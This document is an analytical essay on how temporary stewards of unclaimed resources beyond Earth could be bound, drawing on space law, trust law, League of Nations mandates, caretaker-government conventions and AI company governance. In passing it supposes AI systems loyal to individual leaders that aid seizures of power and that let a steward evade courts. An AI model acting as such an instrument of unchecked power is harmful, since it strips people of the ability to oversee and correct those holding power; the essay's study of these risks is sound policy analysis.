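# Binding the interim stewards of unallocated cosmic resources: trust duties, caretaker limits, lots, rotation and shared keys

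## What interim stewards would hold, and why they are hard to bind

Interim stewardship of cosmic resources means giving a person or body temporary power over matter, energy and locations beyond Earth, to hold on behalf of others while humanity works out what to do with them. The idea belongs to a small literature on the very long-run future, whose writers worry that whoever reaches the stars first will decide for everyone else how they are used. Unallocated resources are those that no one yet owns or has a recognised claim to, above all the ones beyond the Solar System. No such steward exists, and hardly anyone has written about how to control one. Most of the evidence comes from trustees, caretaker governments and other temporary holders of power on Earth, and it applies to space only as far as the two situations are alike.

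### How much is at stake

Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. *How to Make the Future Better*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a country or company that captured much of the rest could outgrow all its rivals without fighting any of them. Forethought adds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars.

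Nobody can reach those stars today, and the period in which somebody can may be short. An 80,000 Hours profile describes small, very fast probes that would build a settlement from local material and then build more probes. A single burst of launches from Earth might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. The profile calls the case very speculative and gives no date. But mistakes would be hard to undo, because nothing outruns light, the universe is expanding, and a fast enough probe with a long enough lead can never be caught by anything sent after it. Writers on the subject call such an event a lock-in, meaning that it greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes.

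### What space law settles and what it leaves open

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have ratified. Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use. Article II makes space and the celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, so no state can acquire the Moon, or a planet of another star, by landing on it. Donald Trump's post of 6 September 2026, "The Moon Is Ours", had no basis in the treaty, as Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explained.

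Martinez and Johnson (2026) argue in *Is space a Global Common?* that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty makes it legally impossible for anyone to own space, including humanity as a whole. The treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" applies to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the only treaty that declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It has 17 parties since Saudi Arabia left, and none of the leading space powers is among them.

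This has two consequences for stewards, neither of which Martinez and Johnson draw. A guardian normally answers to an owner, but here the law recognises no owner who could complain. A steward that stopped another country's probe would also appear to interfere with the freedom that Article I guarantees, so it would need a new treaty, or at least the launching state's consent.

The treaty does not settle whether a company that digs ice out of a lunar crater has appropriated part of the Moon. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they recover but disclaims any sovereignty over the ground. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws of their own. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, reflect the same view of extraction and had 76 signatories by early October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Who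 Owns the Moon?*. Other governments read the treaty differently. According to The Space Review's *Space mining*, Norway and Austria look to the law of the deep seabed, where an international authority manages mining, while Belgium and Ethiopia stress fair shares and equality among states.

The law is even less clear on private claims. Article II bars *national* appropriation, and states are responsible for what their companies do in space, but Forethought notes that it remains unclear which private uses would break the treaty. A firm would be relying on the same ambiguity whether it mined one asteroid or dismantled a planet around another star.

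Governments are trying to narrow these gaps in a working group of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. Its workplan calls for recommended principles in 2027, which the General Assembly might then adopt (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). The group's chair, Steven Freeland, promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six further meetings before the next session, according to an automatic transcript from April 2026 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). The first meeting was due on 24 September, and Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026), written the day after, also describes it as the first of six.

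In July 2025 the hardest question was still whether extracting a resource amounts to appropriating it. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* put the sentence declaring that extraction is not in itself appropriation among the provisions on which they saw no common understanding. The working group has revised the text several times since, and similar wording had provisionally entered the main draft by September 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from a body that campaigns for space settlement. The committee works by consensus, so a single government can hold up the result. The great powers also disagree about the venue. In *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026), a position paper of 23 October 2026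 published by Xinhua, the Chinese government called the existing law increasingly outdated and wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for changing it.

Even if these talks fully succeeded, they would cover little of what stewards would guard. The July 2025 draft defines space resources as extractable, non-living material such as minerals, water and gases. Bracketed text, which the group had not agreed on, would exclude solar energy, but in Forethought's argument, the stars are valuable mostly for their energy.

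### The long reflection and the proposals for delay

The case for leaving all this undivided rests on the long reflection, an idea that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord made well known. It is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what the future should be for. People disagree about ethics, and their descendants may come to think present values badly mistaken, so a choice that nobody can reverse should wait for better judgment. On one way of counting, waiting looks likely to lose little. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so lowering the risk of a bad outcome matters far more than starting early.

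Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson answer that stopping everyone from doing anything irreversible would take something close to a world government, and that a society reorganised around waiting might never stop waiting. The proponents have no easy reply, since the institutions that keep options open could themselves become permanent. The stewards matter because, if nothing binds them, the reflection may end in the lock-in it was meant to avoid.

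Several proposals apply the idea to space without requiring a pause in everything else. The simplest is a moratorium on large-scale extraction or on settlement, either by treaty or through a precedent set by a leading country. Forethought lists outright bans on owning or using certain kinds or quantities of space resources, rules requiring multilateral approval for any claim, and looser norms. It also suggests that future space laws and treaties include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System or for any claim to resources there. A variant would allow such travel only after someone had verified that its purpose was scientific. Forethought expects that an advocate could get a clause like this adopted without much resistance, because so few people think it matters yet.

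Other rules would take effect only after a trigger. Forethought gives two examples: the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and the moment when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion, and the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the space economy is already about a third of the way to the second trigger. Almost all of that $300 billion comes from satellites and the services they provide, and none from mining or settlement. Whoever defines the space economy would therefore decide when the rules take effect. Forethought also favours expiry dates for major new laws, and cites as a precedent Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began under interim agreements.

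80,000 Hours also suggests agreements requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that a later consensus could still change their course.

Enforcing the delay in these proposals would require someone to verify that a probe is scientific, measure the space economy, or grant the multilateral approval. The proposals give little detail about who would do this, and even less about what would bind them. That is understandable in a list of ideas that Forethought itself describes as not deeply vetted, but it is a large omission because a body able to stop every other launch to the stars would also be best placed to launch its own.

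80,000 Hours suggests that governments may agree on the far future more readily than on asteroid mining or debris, since they care little about such remote gains and can use a vote on them to show goodwill. It adds that this may not hold in practice, and that such agreements might not last long enough to matter. But a government that gives up a claim because the claim is worth nothing to it also has little reason to pay for a guard, and good reason to reconsider once probes become affordable.

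### Detection, judgment and compulsion

A caretaker controls the property, knows more about it than the absent owner does, and has interests of their own. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. On Earth, somebody stronger can usually step in. An employer can dismiss the caretaker, a court can order repayment, and voters can choose another government. Stewards of cosmic resources would face weaker checks. The people with most to lose may not have been born, no owner would have standing to sue, and the stewards might be more powerful than whoever appointed them.

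To enforce a steward's duties, someone has to detect a breach, someone has to judge that it is one, and someone has to compel a remedy. A safeguard fails if any of these steps fails. Even perfect monitoring achieves nothing if no tribunal can act on its reports or if the steward can ignore the ruling.

Present space law is thin on all three. Under the July 2025 draft, states would report the nature, location and results of their resource activities to the UN Secretary-General, so detection would depend on self-reporting. A state that fears harmful interference could ask for consultations, but the draft mentions a mechanism for settling disputes only in a long list of things that governments might develop later. The 1967 treaty created no court or police force to compel compliance, according to the headline of Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). One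 member of the working group has proposed that states consider an international body to ensure compliance, without specifying its powers. Another member wants the principles to be expressly non-binding, and Space Renaissance International opposes any supranational authority to approve or manage resource activities, arguing that national licensing and consultation are enough.

Distance makes the third step harder. No court can recall a probe that has left the Solar System unless the probe has a working receiver and is designed to obey recall orders, so for extrasolar resources most of the compelling has to happen before launch.

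Advanced AI makes stewards harder to bind because it could replace the people they have always needed. A regent or military governor needed clerks to draft orders, soldiers to carry them out and judges to uphold them, and any of these could refuse, leak or resign. This was a check on the steward, though seldom a deliberate one. Forethought warns that AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders rather than to institutions, which it connects with AI-assisted seizures of power. It also warns that even democracies could slide into autocracy once human labour is no longer economically or militarily necessary. A steward who used AI in place of staff would have no clerks who could report a breach and no soldiers who could refuse to defend it. The same technology would probably also build the probes, so a steward may gain the means to take the resources at the same time as the means to do without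 human helpers.

### The council of nine

To compare the safeguards, suppose that a treaty appoints a council of nine people and gives them a thirty-year mandate to keep everything beyond the Solar System unclaimed. The council tracks departing spacecraft, licenses or refuses any launch out of the Solar System, and commands interceptors that can stop an unlicensed one. It faces three temptations.

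One member has a stake in a firm that wants launch rights. The member could help the firm without stealing anything, by putting in a sympathetic word about its "scientific" mission or quietly delaying a competitor's application. The other eight would probably condemn the favour if they knew of it, and they have the votes to undo it before the launch, but it would be hard to detect.

Some years later the council hears that a foreign government may be secretly preparing probes. A majority proposes to send the council's own probes first, "to protect" the resources until the mandate ends. Nobody hides this plan, and some of its supporters are sincere. But a probe that keeps everyone else out of a star system is hard to tell apart from one that has taken it, and the council could not bring it back if the rumour proved false. The outcome depends on who decides whether the mandate covers this kind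 of protection, and on whether they decide before the launch.

At the end of its thirty years, the council wants to extend its term. It argues that the reflection is unfinished, that no successor is ready and that an unguarded sky would invite a race, and all of this may be true. An overstay would be obvious because the end date is fixed. But the council still commands the interceptors, so anyone who wanted it gone would need another way to force it out.

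## Stewards as trustees: what a duty of loyalty can do

Trust law developed to control people who hold property for someone too young, too ill or too far away to watch them, whereas employment contracts and elections depend on a principal who pays attention. Leslie (2010), in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, explains that trust law is strict because beneficiaries are bad at monitoring, cannot easily leave, and get no help from market pressure. These problems would be worse for people whose interest in another star system lies thousands of years ahead. Trust lawyers have not made this argument about space, but it follows from their account of why the law is strict.

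### Trustee, beneficiary and property

A trust begins when an owner, called the settlor, hands property to a trustee to manage for a beneficiary. The trustee can sell, lease or invest as an owner could, but the gains belong to the beneficiary. The settlor gives up control of the assets, as Cooper (2008) writes in *Empty Promises*, and the trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest.

In the council of nine, the states that sign the treaty would be the settlors, the nine members the trustees, and everyone who may one day have a claim the beneficiaries. The trust property is harder to identify, because no state owns the stars and so none can put them in trust. The states can instead hand over powers, such as those to license launches and command interceptors. The law already imposes fiduciary duties on people, such as company directors, who hold powers over others' interests without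 holding title, so the council's members could still owe such duties. But the treaty would have to write out the duties in full, since no court would supply them automatically.

Loyalty and impartiality are two of the four duties that matter most. Loyalty requires the trustee to run the trust for the beneficiaries and keep personal interests out of it. Impartiality applies when beneficiaries want different things. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein 2005) gives the common case of a trust that supports a widow for life and then passes to her children, one of whom is the trustee. Every dollar spent on the mother reduces what the children inherit, and the trustee must give due regard to both. The council's beneficiaries would have far more varied interests. They would include people alive when its mandate ends and people born a million years later, and some would want the galaxy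 settled while others would want it left alone.

The duty of preservation requires a trustee to take control of the property, protect it and keep it separate from the trustee's own. This duty can apply even when the settlor directs otherwise. According to a Jotwell review of Langbein's *Burn the Rembrandt?* (2010), an owner may destroy his own Rembrandt but cannot order trustees to do it. That article also cites a Missouri case in which neighbours sued and the court refused to carry out a direction to raze a house worth $40,000. For cosmic resources, preservation would mostly mean stopping people from starting new activities.

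The duty to account requires a trustee to keep clear records and show them. Langbein notes that American courts resolve doubts against a trustee who keeps poor records. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute published in 2000, also requires the trustee to volunteer the facts that beneficiaries need to protect themselves, whereas older law let the trustee wait to be asked.

The settlor can weaken some of these duties. Strict loyalty is a default rule, so a trust document can permit conflicts of interest that the law would otherwise forbid. Leslie (2005) argues against treating trustees' duties as mere defaults, and Langbein himself accepts a minimum, including good faith, that no settlor can waive. A treaty's drafters would face pressure to write exceptions, because the states with the best rockets would be both settlors and likely applicants for launch rights.

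### The strict loyalty rule and its critic

The classic case is *Keech v. Sandford*, which the English Lord Chancellor decided on 31 October 1726. A man who held the lease of a market's profits left his estate to a trustee for an infant. Before the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee took the new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor did not say there was any fraud, but he ordered the trustee to hand the lease to the child and account for the profits since the renewal. The decree also protected the trustee against obligations under the lease. The Lord Chancellor admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could take leases that landlords had refused to renew, few leases would ever be renewed for beneficiaries.

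Modern American courts apply the same logic through the "no further inquiry" rule. The beneficiary has to show only that the trustee had a personal interest in the transaction. The court does not ask whether the price was fair or whether the trustee meant well. The beneficiary can then keep the deal or undo it, and the trustee surrenders any profit, even if the trust lost nothing. In Leslie's example, a trustee who is also an accountant hires his own firm to do the trust's tax returns at its usual rate. Charging the market price is no defence, but he could have avoided the problem by disclosing the arrangement and getting approval from the beneficiaries or a court beforehand.

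Langbein thinks this rule punishes honest people and sometimes hurts the beneficiaries. In *In re Will of Gleeson*, a 1955 Illinois case, a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who already farmed the land as her tenant, renewed his own lease for a year because another tenant might be hard to find in time. He told two of the beneficiaries, and the trust lost nothing. The court still made him give up his profits. Langbein thinks the decision encourages trustees in this position to leave the field unplanted.

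Langbein also explains the rule historically. When the English Court of Chancery settled it, around 1800, the court took evidence through written questions that the parties drafted in advance, with no cross-examination. Lord Chancellor Eldon said in 1803 that "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most such cases. Banning all conflicts made sense if judges could not tell harmless conflicts from harmful ones. Courts now have pre-trial disclosure and oral testimony, and professional trustees keep written records, so he would let a trustee defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. Company law made a similar change long ago.

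Leslie answers that better courts do not help beneficiaries who never find out about a breach, or who have nobody able to sue. She is thinking chiefly of charities, whose directors are mostly honest volunteers. A loose standard of "fairness" lets them talk themselves into approving a colleague's proposal, because people overrate their own objectivity and dislike challenging a friend. Yeshiva University put millions of dollars into a hedge fund controlled by Ezra Merkin, the chair of its investment committee, and New York's attorney general alleged that he passed the money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Merkin also sat on the investment committee of another charity, the UJA Federation, which never invested with him. The Federation barred committee members from managing its money and would not hire a manager whose strategy it did not understand. Two boards are weak evidence about rules in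 general, but Leslie's point is that no law had required the Federation to adopt either safeguard.

Their disagreement matters less for the council than for family trusts. Langbein would still ban conflicts outright where the incentives are perverse and abuse is hard to detect, and his example is an athlete betting on their own team's performance. A council member with shares in a launch company fits that description better than the farmer in *Gleeson*. Over-deterrence also does less harm here, because a body whose job is to leave things alone has few profitable deals to lose. The main exception is emergencies, for which both writers rely on advance approval.

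### Who could sue

A private trust depends on somebody going to court to enforce it, and Langbein notes that normally only its beneficiaries can. English judges held more than two centuries ago that a trust is valid only if there is somebody in whose favour a court can order performance.

A trust can be valid even if its beneficiaries are not yet born. Family trusts often benefit future grandchildren, and when their interests come before a court, a judge can appoint a guardian to argue for them. This works because everyone knows roughly what a grandchild wants from a fund. The long reflection, however, exists because nobody knows what the beneficiaries ought to want. One guardian might represent people who would fill the galaxy with life, and another might represent people who would keep it wild. They would argue opposite sides about the same launch, and a judge could not choose between them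 without settling the question the reflection was meant to leave open.

A treaty could narrow the problem by defining the benefit as keeping choices open. A court can often recognise an irreversible act without deciding what is ultimately good. This definition would not be neutral, because it would disadvantage anyone who believes early settlement is urgent, but it would give a guardian something definite to argue.

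Someone would still have to enforce these duties in court, and existing law offers several models. Charities' beneficiaries are too vaguely defined to sue, so the enforcer is usually a public official, in the United States the state attorney general. Leslie's account of this system is discouraging. Only a small minority of states have a dedicated charity bureau, the work competes with the office's other duties, and announcing an investigation can stop donations to a charity, so officials prefer to raise concerns privately. Her evidence dates from 2010 and concerns ordinary charities, but a treaty's public enforcer might hesitate for a similar reason, since publicly accusing the council could encourage other countries to launch. Langbein adds that a trustee who gets the attorney general's approval for a conflicted deal has practical immunity. If the council had only one enforcer, it could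 escape accountability by capturing that person.

Another model is the purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of people. Since 1997, the Cayman Islands has allowed a settlor to name an enforcer, who can sue the trustees if they neglect the purpose. The Uniform Trust Code also allows purpose trusts with an appointed enforcer, but caps many of them at twenty-one years, less than the council's thirty-year mandate. This model works well when the beneficiaries have not been decided, because the purpose can be to keep the resources unclaimed. An enforcer chosen or paid by the trustees would be a weak check on them, so the treaty would do better to name several enforcers from governments with opposing views on settlement.

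Courts have sometimes let living people speak for later ones. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed children to sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and generations yet unborn. The ruling revived the lawsuit but did not cancel any licence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on narrower grounds in 2021, when it found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. It relied on the future freedom of the young people who had brought the case, and said that unborn people hold no individual rights they could assert.

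Constitutional references to future generations have spread much faster than the power to enforce them. Fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, and more than half did by 2021, according to research cited by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*. Most of the commissioners and similar bodies that governments have set up to defend those generations have no binding authority and rely on advocacy and reports. They are also easy to remove. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and appointed no successor when the first one's term ended.

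### Governments as fiduciaries of humanity

Some legal theorists think states are already trustees of a kind, so a stewardship treaty would only spell out existing duties. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent develop this view in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). Drawing on Kant, they argue that a state's power over people who mostly never agreed to it is legitimate authority only if the state exercises it on their behalf, much as a parent's authority exists for the child. They add that because international law gives each state a territory whose borders the rest of humanity must respect, the state also owes something to outsiders, such as a fair hearing for refugees. If they are right, a state or council with power over the resources of other stars would owe duties to all humanity, whether or not it had signed a treaty.

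Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob attacked this family of theories in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016). Their objection rests on the account of loyalty in their *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, where loyalty depends partly on how a person deliberates and how firmly she is committed. A trustee who does the right thing only because a bribe fell through has not been loyal. International law mostly concerns what states do. A government that keeps a treaty out of pure self-interest has still kept it, so calling the government a fiduciary seems to add a requirement that international law does not contain.

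In their reply, *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent deny that loyalty in law includes free-standing rules about deliberation. They say that many and perhaps most fiduciary theorists reject that idea. Economists of law treat fiduciary duties as default contract terms that protect beneficiaries from opportunism, and are indifferent to the fiduciary's thoughts. The legal scholar Matthew Conaglen thinks loyalty rules exist to remove distractions that might interfere with the fiduciary's other duties.

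The dispute matters for the council's proposal to send probes "to protect" the resources, because members who wanted to keep a star system and members who wanted to guard it would vote for the same launch. If loyalty concerns conduct alone, a judge would ask whether the mandate allows the launch and whether it was prudent. On Galoob and Leib's account, the judge would also need the minutes, the private messages and some way to tell sincerity from a prepared story. The conduct test looks like the better safeguard, because someone outside the council can check whether it has been met. Still, Leib and Galoob give a good reason not to rely on the theory alone. A duty that arises from holding power does not by itself provide a plaintiff or a court, and the largest experiment with trusteeship between nations ran into trouble because it lacked both.

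### The League of Nations' "sacred trust"

After the First World War the victors took Germany's colonies and placed them under mandates supervised by the League of Nations. The League's covenant described the well-being of the colonies' peoples as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1920. It had to promote the inhabitants' welfare and report every year to the League, but it could also govern the territory as an integral part of South Africa.

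The League dissolved in 1946, and the body that read the reports dissolved with it. South Africa asked to annex the territory, the United Nations General Assembly refused, and South Africa soon stopped reporting. In an advisory opinion of 1950, the International Court of Justice said that the mandate had survived the League and that the United Nations should take over its supervision. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and South Africa kept governing the territory and extended its apartheid laws to it.

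In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued. Six years later the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote defeated the claim without a ruling on apartheid. The majority held that only the League's organs, not its individual members, had ever had a legal right to enforce a mandatory power's duties to the inhabitants. They also refused to recognise a general right of states to sue in the public interest. So the League no longer existed, the inhabitants had no access to the Court, and the states that did have access lacked standing.

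The General Assembly declared the mandate over in October 1966, and the Security Council later asked the Court about the legal consequences. In June 1971 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw immediately. South Africa left nearly nineteen years later, when Namibia became independent in March 1990 after a guerrilla war, sanctions, a settlement that also covered Cuban troops in Angola, and an election under UN supervision. The opinion gave other governments a legal ground for refusing to treat the territory as South African, but the war and the settlement probably did more to end the occupation.

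The International Court of Justice has since closed part of the gap. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) it held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another over a breach, even one that did not harm it directly. A one-sentence clause in a stewardship treaty could likewise let any signatory sue if the council broke its duties. The clause would not help people whom no signatory was willing to represent.

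Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate, is the more encouraging case. Australia ran it under a League mandate and then a UN trusteeship, both shared with Britain and New Zealand. The three governments' phosphate commission mined the island and supplied their farmers at prices below the world market. Nauru became independent in 1968, and in 1989 it sued Australia over the cost of restoring the mined-out land. Australia objected that the claim came too late and that the UN had ended the trusteeship without reserving Nauru's claim. The Court rejected both objections in 1992. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars without admitting liability, and Britain and New Zealand contributed.

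Nauru received the money decades after the phosphate was gone, and it did so because it had become a state that could go to court. Its trustee was also a government with a reputation to protect and the money to pay. If a council stripped a star system that people were meant to inherit, it might have no comparable compensation to offer them.

### Charitable duties at AI companies

Two AI companies have tried forms of trust in their own governance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect part of the company's board, and that part grows to a majority as time passes and the company raises money. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, and its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term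 benefit.

The company presented the trust as an experiment and allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It did not announce how large these majorities had to be. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The people with standing to sue are therefore mostly those whose commercial interests the trustees may have to oppose. No court has yet ruled on what the trustees owe humanity.

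OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary. It then sought to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated mission against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and allowed it in October 2025, on conditions. Under Delaware's terms, the non-profit has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission. A safety committee of the non-profit can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

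The underfunded charity officials Leslie describes would seldom secure conditions like these. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object before it could proceed, whereas a regulator who steps in after a breach has to sue. But the conditions rely heavily on directors appointed by the non-profit to police a company whose board can share members with the non-profit's own. Leslie distrusts this arrangement.

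Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, tried to enforce its charitable purpose through a private lawsuit in 2024. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion paid to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the case, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

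The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off as August 2021. Musk said he had grasped the full change only in 2023, but the jury did not accept that this saved his claim. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI was pursuing a separate appeal in July, about trade secrets.

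A three-year limitation period would suit stewards poorly. If the council hid a breach until its last year, the time to challenge it might run out before anyone knew of it, unless the treaty started the period at discovery or at the end of the mandate. *Nauru* shows that international judges can hear claims after longer delays. Musk's suit also shows that when enforcement is left to a donor, the donor who sues may be a competitor. He owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. States that sued the council would likewise often be states that wanted to launch.

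### The council's three temptations in court

Suppose the treaty gives the council the duties of a trustee, lets any signatory or appointed enforcer sue, and creates an independent court whose orders governments carry out.

The member who speaks up for a launch company while holding its shares would lose the profit. An enforcer would need to prove only the shareholding and the member's part in the decision, not that the "scientific" mission was a sham. Cancelling the licence could be harder, since trust law often protects outsiders who dealt with a trustee in good faith, and the company might say that it knew nothing of the favour. The treaty should make such licences voidable whether or not the company knew. Detecting these conflicts would still be difficult. Compulsory disclosure of members' holdings would help, as would a rule that missing records count against the member, but a relative's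 investment or a promise of a later job leaves little trace. Competitors whose applications had stalled would have the strongest reason to investigate.

Trust law offers less guidance on sending the council's own probes. Nobody on the council need profit, so the strict loyalty rule may not apply, and the judge would have to fall back on prudence, impartiality and the terms of the mandate. Langbein's preferred procedure fits better: the council would ask the court for permission before launching, and guardians for the various beneficiaries would respond. The judge would hear the evidence about the foreign programme in secret if necessary. Someone who will not command the probes would then make the decision before the launch. This procedure could still fail in an emergency, because the council might say that the rival would be gone before the hearing ended. To address this, a treaty could fix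 in advance what the council may do without the court's permission, such as intercepting the rival's craft near Earth.

The law is clearest when the thirty years run out. The council's powers end, and it could not justify staying by arguing that no successor is ready, because courts have long held that a trust does not fail for want of a trustee and will appoint one. A council that stayed would be acting without authority and would owe an account of everything it did. But the court has no interceptors, so in this version its orders work only if governments are strong enough and willing to enforce them, which they were not for South West Africa in 1971.

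If the council runs its records, tracking and interceptors through AI systems that no court can inspect or overrule, Langbein's case for trusting judges with the facts fails, because it relied on paper trails, disclosure and cross-examination. A judge who cannot examine the system that wrote the records is back in Eldon's position in 1803. That is a good argument for the strict loyalty rule, which needs fewer facts. But someone must still find out about the member's shares, and the most likely source is the AI system that handled the licence application. If that system provides no evidence, the court could presume the worst and order the member to repay the money, but the member could ignore the order.

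The request to launch probes would reach the court with evidence that only the council's systems had gathered and nobody else could test. A careful judge would refuse permission, but the interceptors and probes take commands only from the council, so the refusal would not stop them. An order to leave office would also have no effect without human staff who could side with the court. Some AI researchers propose training AI systems to act as fiduciaries themselves, which could restore some ability to refuse the council's orders. Otherwise, the court would have to rely on some government still being able to compel the council.

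## Limits on what stewards may decide, and dates on which their power expires

Trustees decide a great deal for themselves, and stewards would be easier to check if they had less to decide. On this view, the council of nine should keep everything beyond the Solar System as it found it and leave all decisions about its use to its successors. Parliamentary democracies have long had a similar rule for governments that lose an election, which usually stay in office until another can replace them. Most caretaker governments serve for weeks rather than decades, and scholars who study them have not applied their findings to space, but caretakers too could use their power to bind their successors.

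### What a caretaker government may do

In Australia, the caretaker period begins when the Governor-General dissolves the House of Representatives before an election. Ministers then have no House to answer to, and voters may soon replace them. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), the government avoids significant appointments, major contracts and major policy decisions that would commit its successor. Ordinary administration continues.

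Officials have to judge what counts as major. A decision may qualify because it is expensive, or because the parties are arguing about it in the campaign. The minister can temporarily fill a post that cannot stay empty, and officials can add a clause to an urgent contract that lets the next government cancel it. When a major decision cannot wait, the minister usually consults the opposition's spokesperson, explains the urgency and discusses alternatives, but does not need the opposition's agreement. An Australian government once did this before sending aid to drought-hit areas.

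New Zealand expects more of caretaker governments. Under its Cabinet Manual, ministers should defer significant decisions while it is unclear who will govern. If a decision cannot wait, they should make a temporary arrangement, such as rolling over a contract for a short period. If that is impossible too, they should consult the other parties to find out whether a majority of parliament supports the decision. If the election has a clear winner, the outgoing government starts nothing new, and on anything too important to wait it follows the incoming government's advice, even when it disagrees.

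Britain had no published manual of this kind until 2011. Hazell and Riddle (2010), writing shortly before a general election, called clearer guidance on caretakers "particularly urgent" and recommended a manual covering the same subjects as New Zealand's. Under the British manual, ministers should put off major policy decisions, large contracts and some senior appointments or, if they cannot, use temporary arrangements or consult the opposition. Democratic Audit's *What will the long term impact of the Cabinet Manual be?* (2015) reports continuing disagreement about whether the manual should oblige a defeated prime minister to stay until a successor is clear. New Zealand's manual records only that ministers usually stay.

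### Why conventions hold without courts

Almost none of this is law. The Australian guidance describes itself as neither legally binding nor a set of hard and fast rules, and New Zealand has no statute on the powers of caretakers. A caretaker government remains the lawful government, with all its legal powers, until a successor takes over, because somebody must be able to act in an emergency. Law professor Philip Joseph (in *Coalition negotiations*) calls the New Zealand convention a binding rule of political obligation, which works because the people it affects accept it as the correct standard of conduct.

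Boston, Levine and colleagues conclude in *Caretaker Government and the Evolution of Caretaker Conventions in New Zealand* that the main safeguard of the caretaker convention is continuing scrutiny, since a government that plainly breaks the convention is likely to suffer politically, perhaps for years. Each large party also expects to be the incoming government one day, which gives it a reason to behave well as the outgoing one.

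Scrutiny fails when nobody knows about the breach. While he was Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison secretly had himself appointed to several of his colleagues' ministries. The House of Representatives censured him in November 2022. Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, calls the motion unprecedented in *The Disintegration of Constitutional Conventions*. By then Morrison had lost office at an election, and the motion carried no penalty.

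A few limits are legal, and the clearest is a date, because nobody has to decide whether a case is "major" or "controversial". Under New Zealand's Constitution Act, ministers who lose their seats can stay in their posts for only 28 days. *After close vote, New Zealand must wait weeks for new government* (2026) reported that the finance minister, Nicola Willis, had four more weeks in her post after losing her seat in November 2026.

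Conventions also vary between countries. A mid-1990s survey of fourteen parliamentary democracies, cited by Boston and colleagues, found that only Germany, Ireland and France under its Fourth Republic had no convention against caretakers making important decisions. Germany has less need of one because its parliament can remove a government between elections only by choosing the next. Irish caretakers used their full powers and made political appointments to state boards.

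### New Zealand, July 1984

The wording of New Zealand's rule comes from a three-day crisis. In June 1984 the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, who was also finance minister, called a snap election. Traders expected the opposition Labour Party to win and devalue the currency, so they sold New Zealand dollars. One Friday early in the campaign, the Reserve Bank sold $256 million of foreign currency and ended the day with $240 million of liquid reserves, according to Easton's *From Run to Float* (1989).

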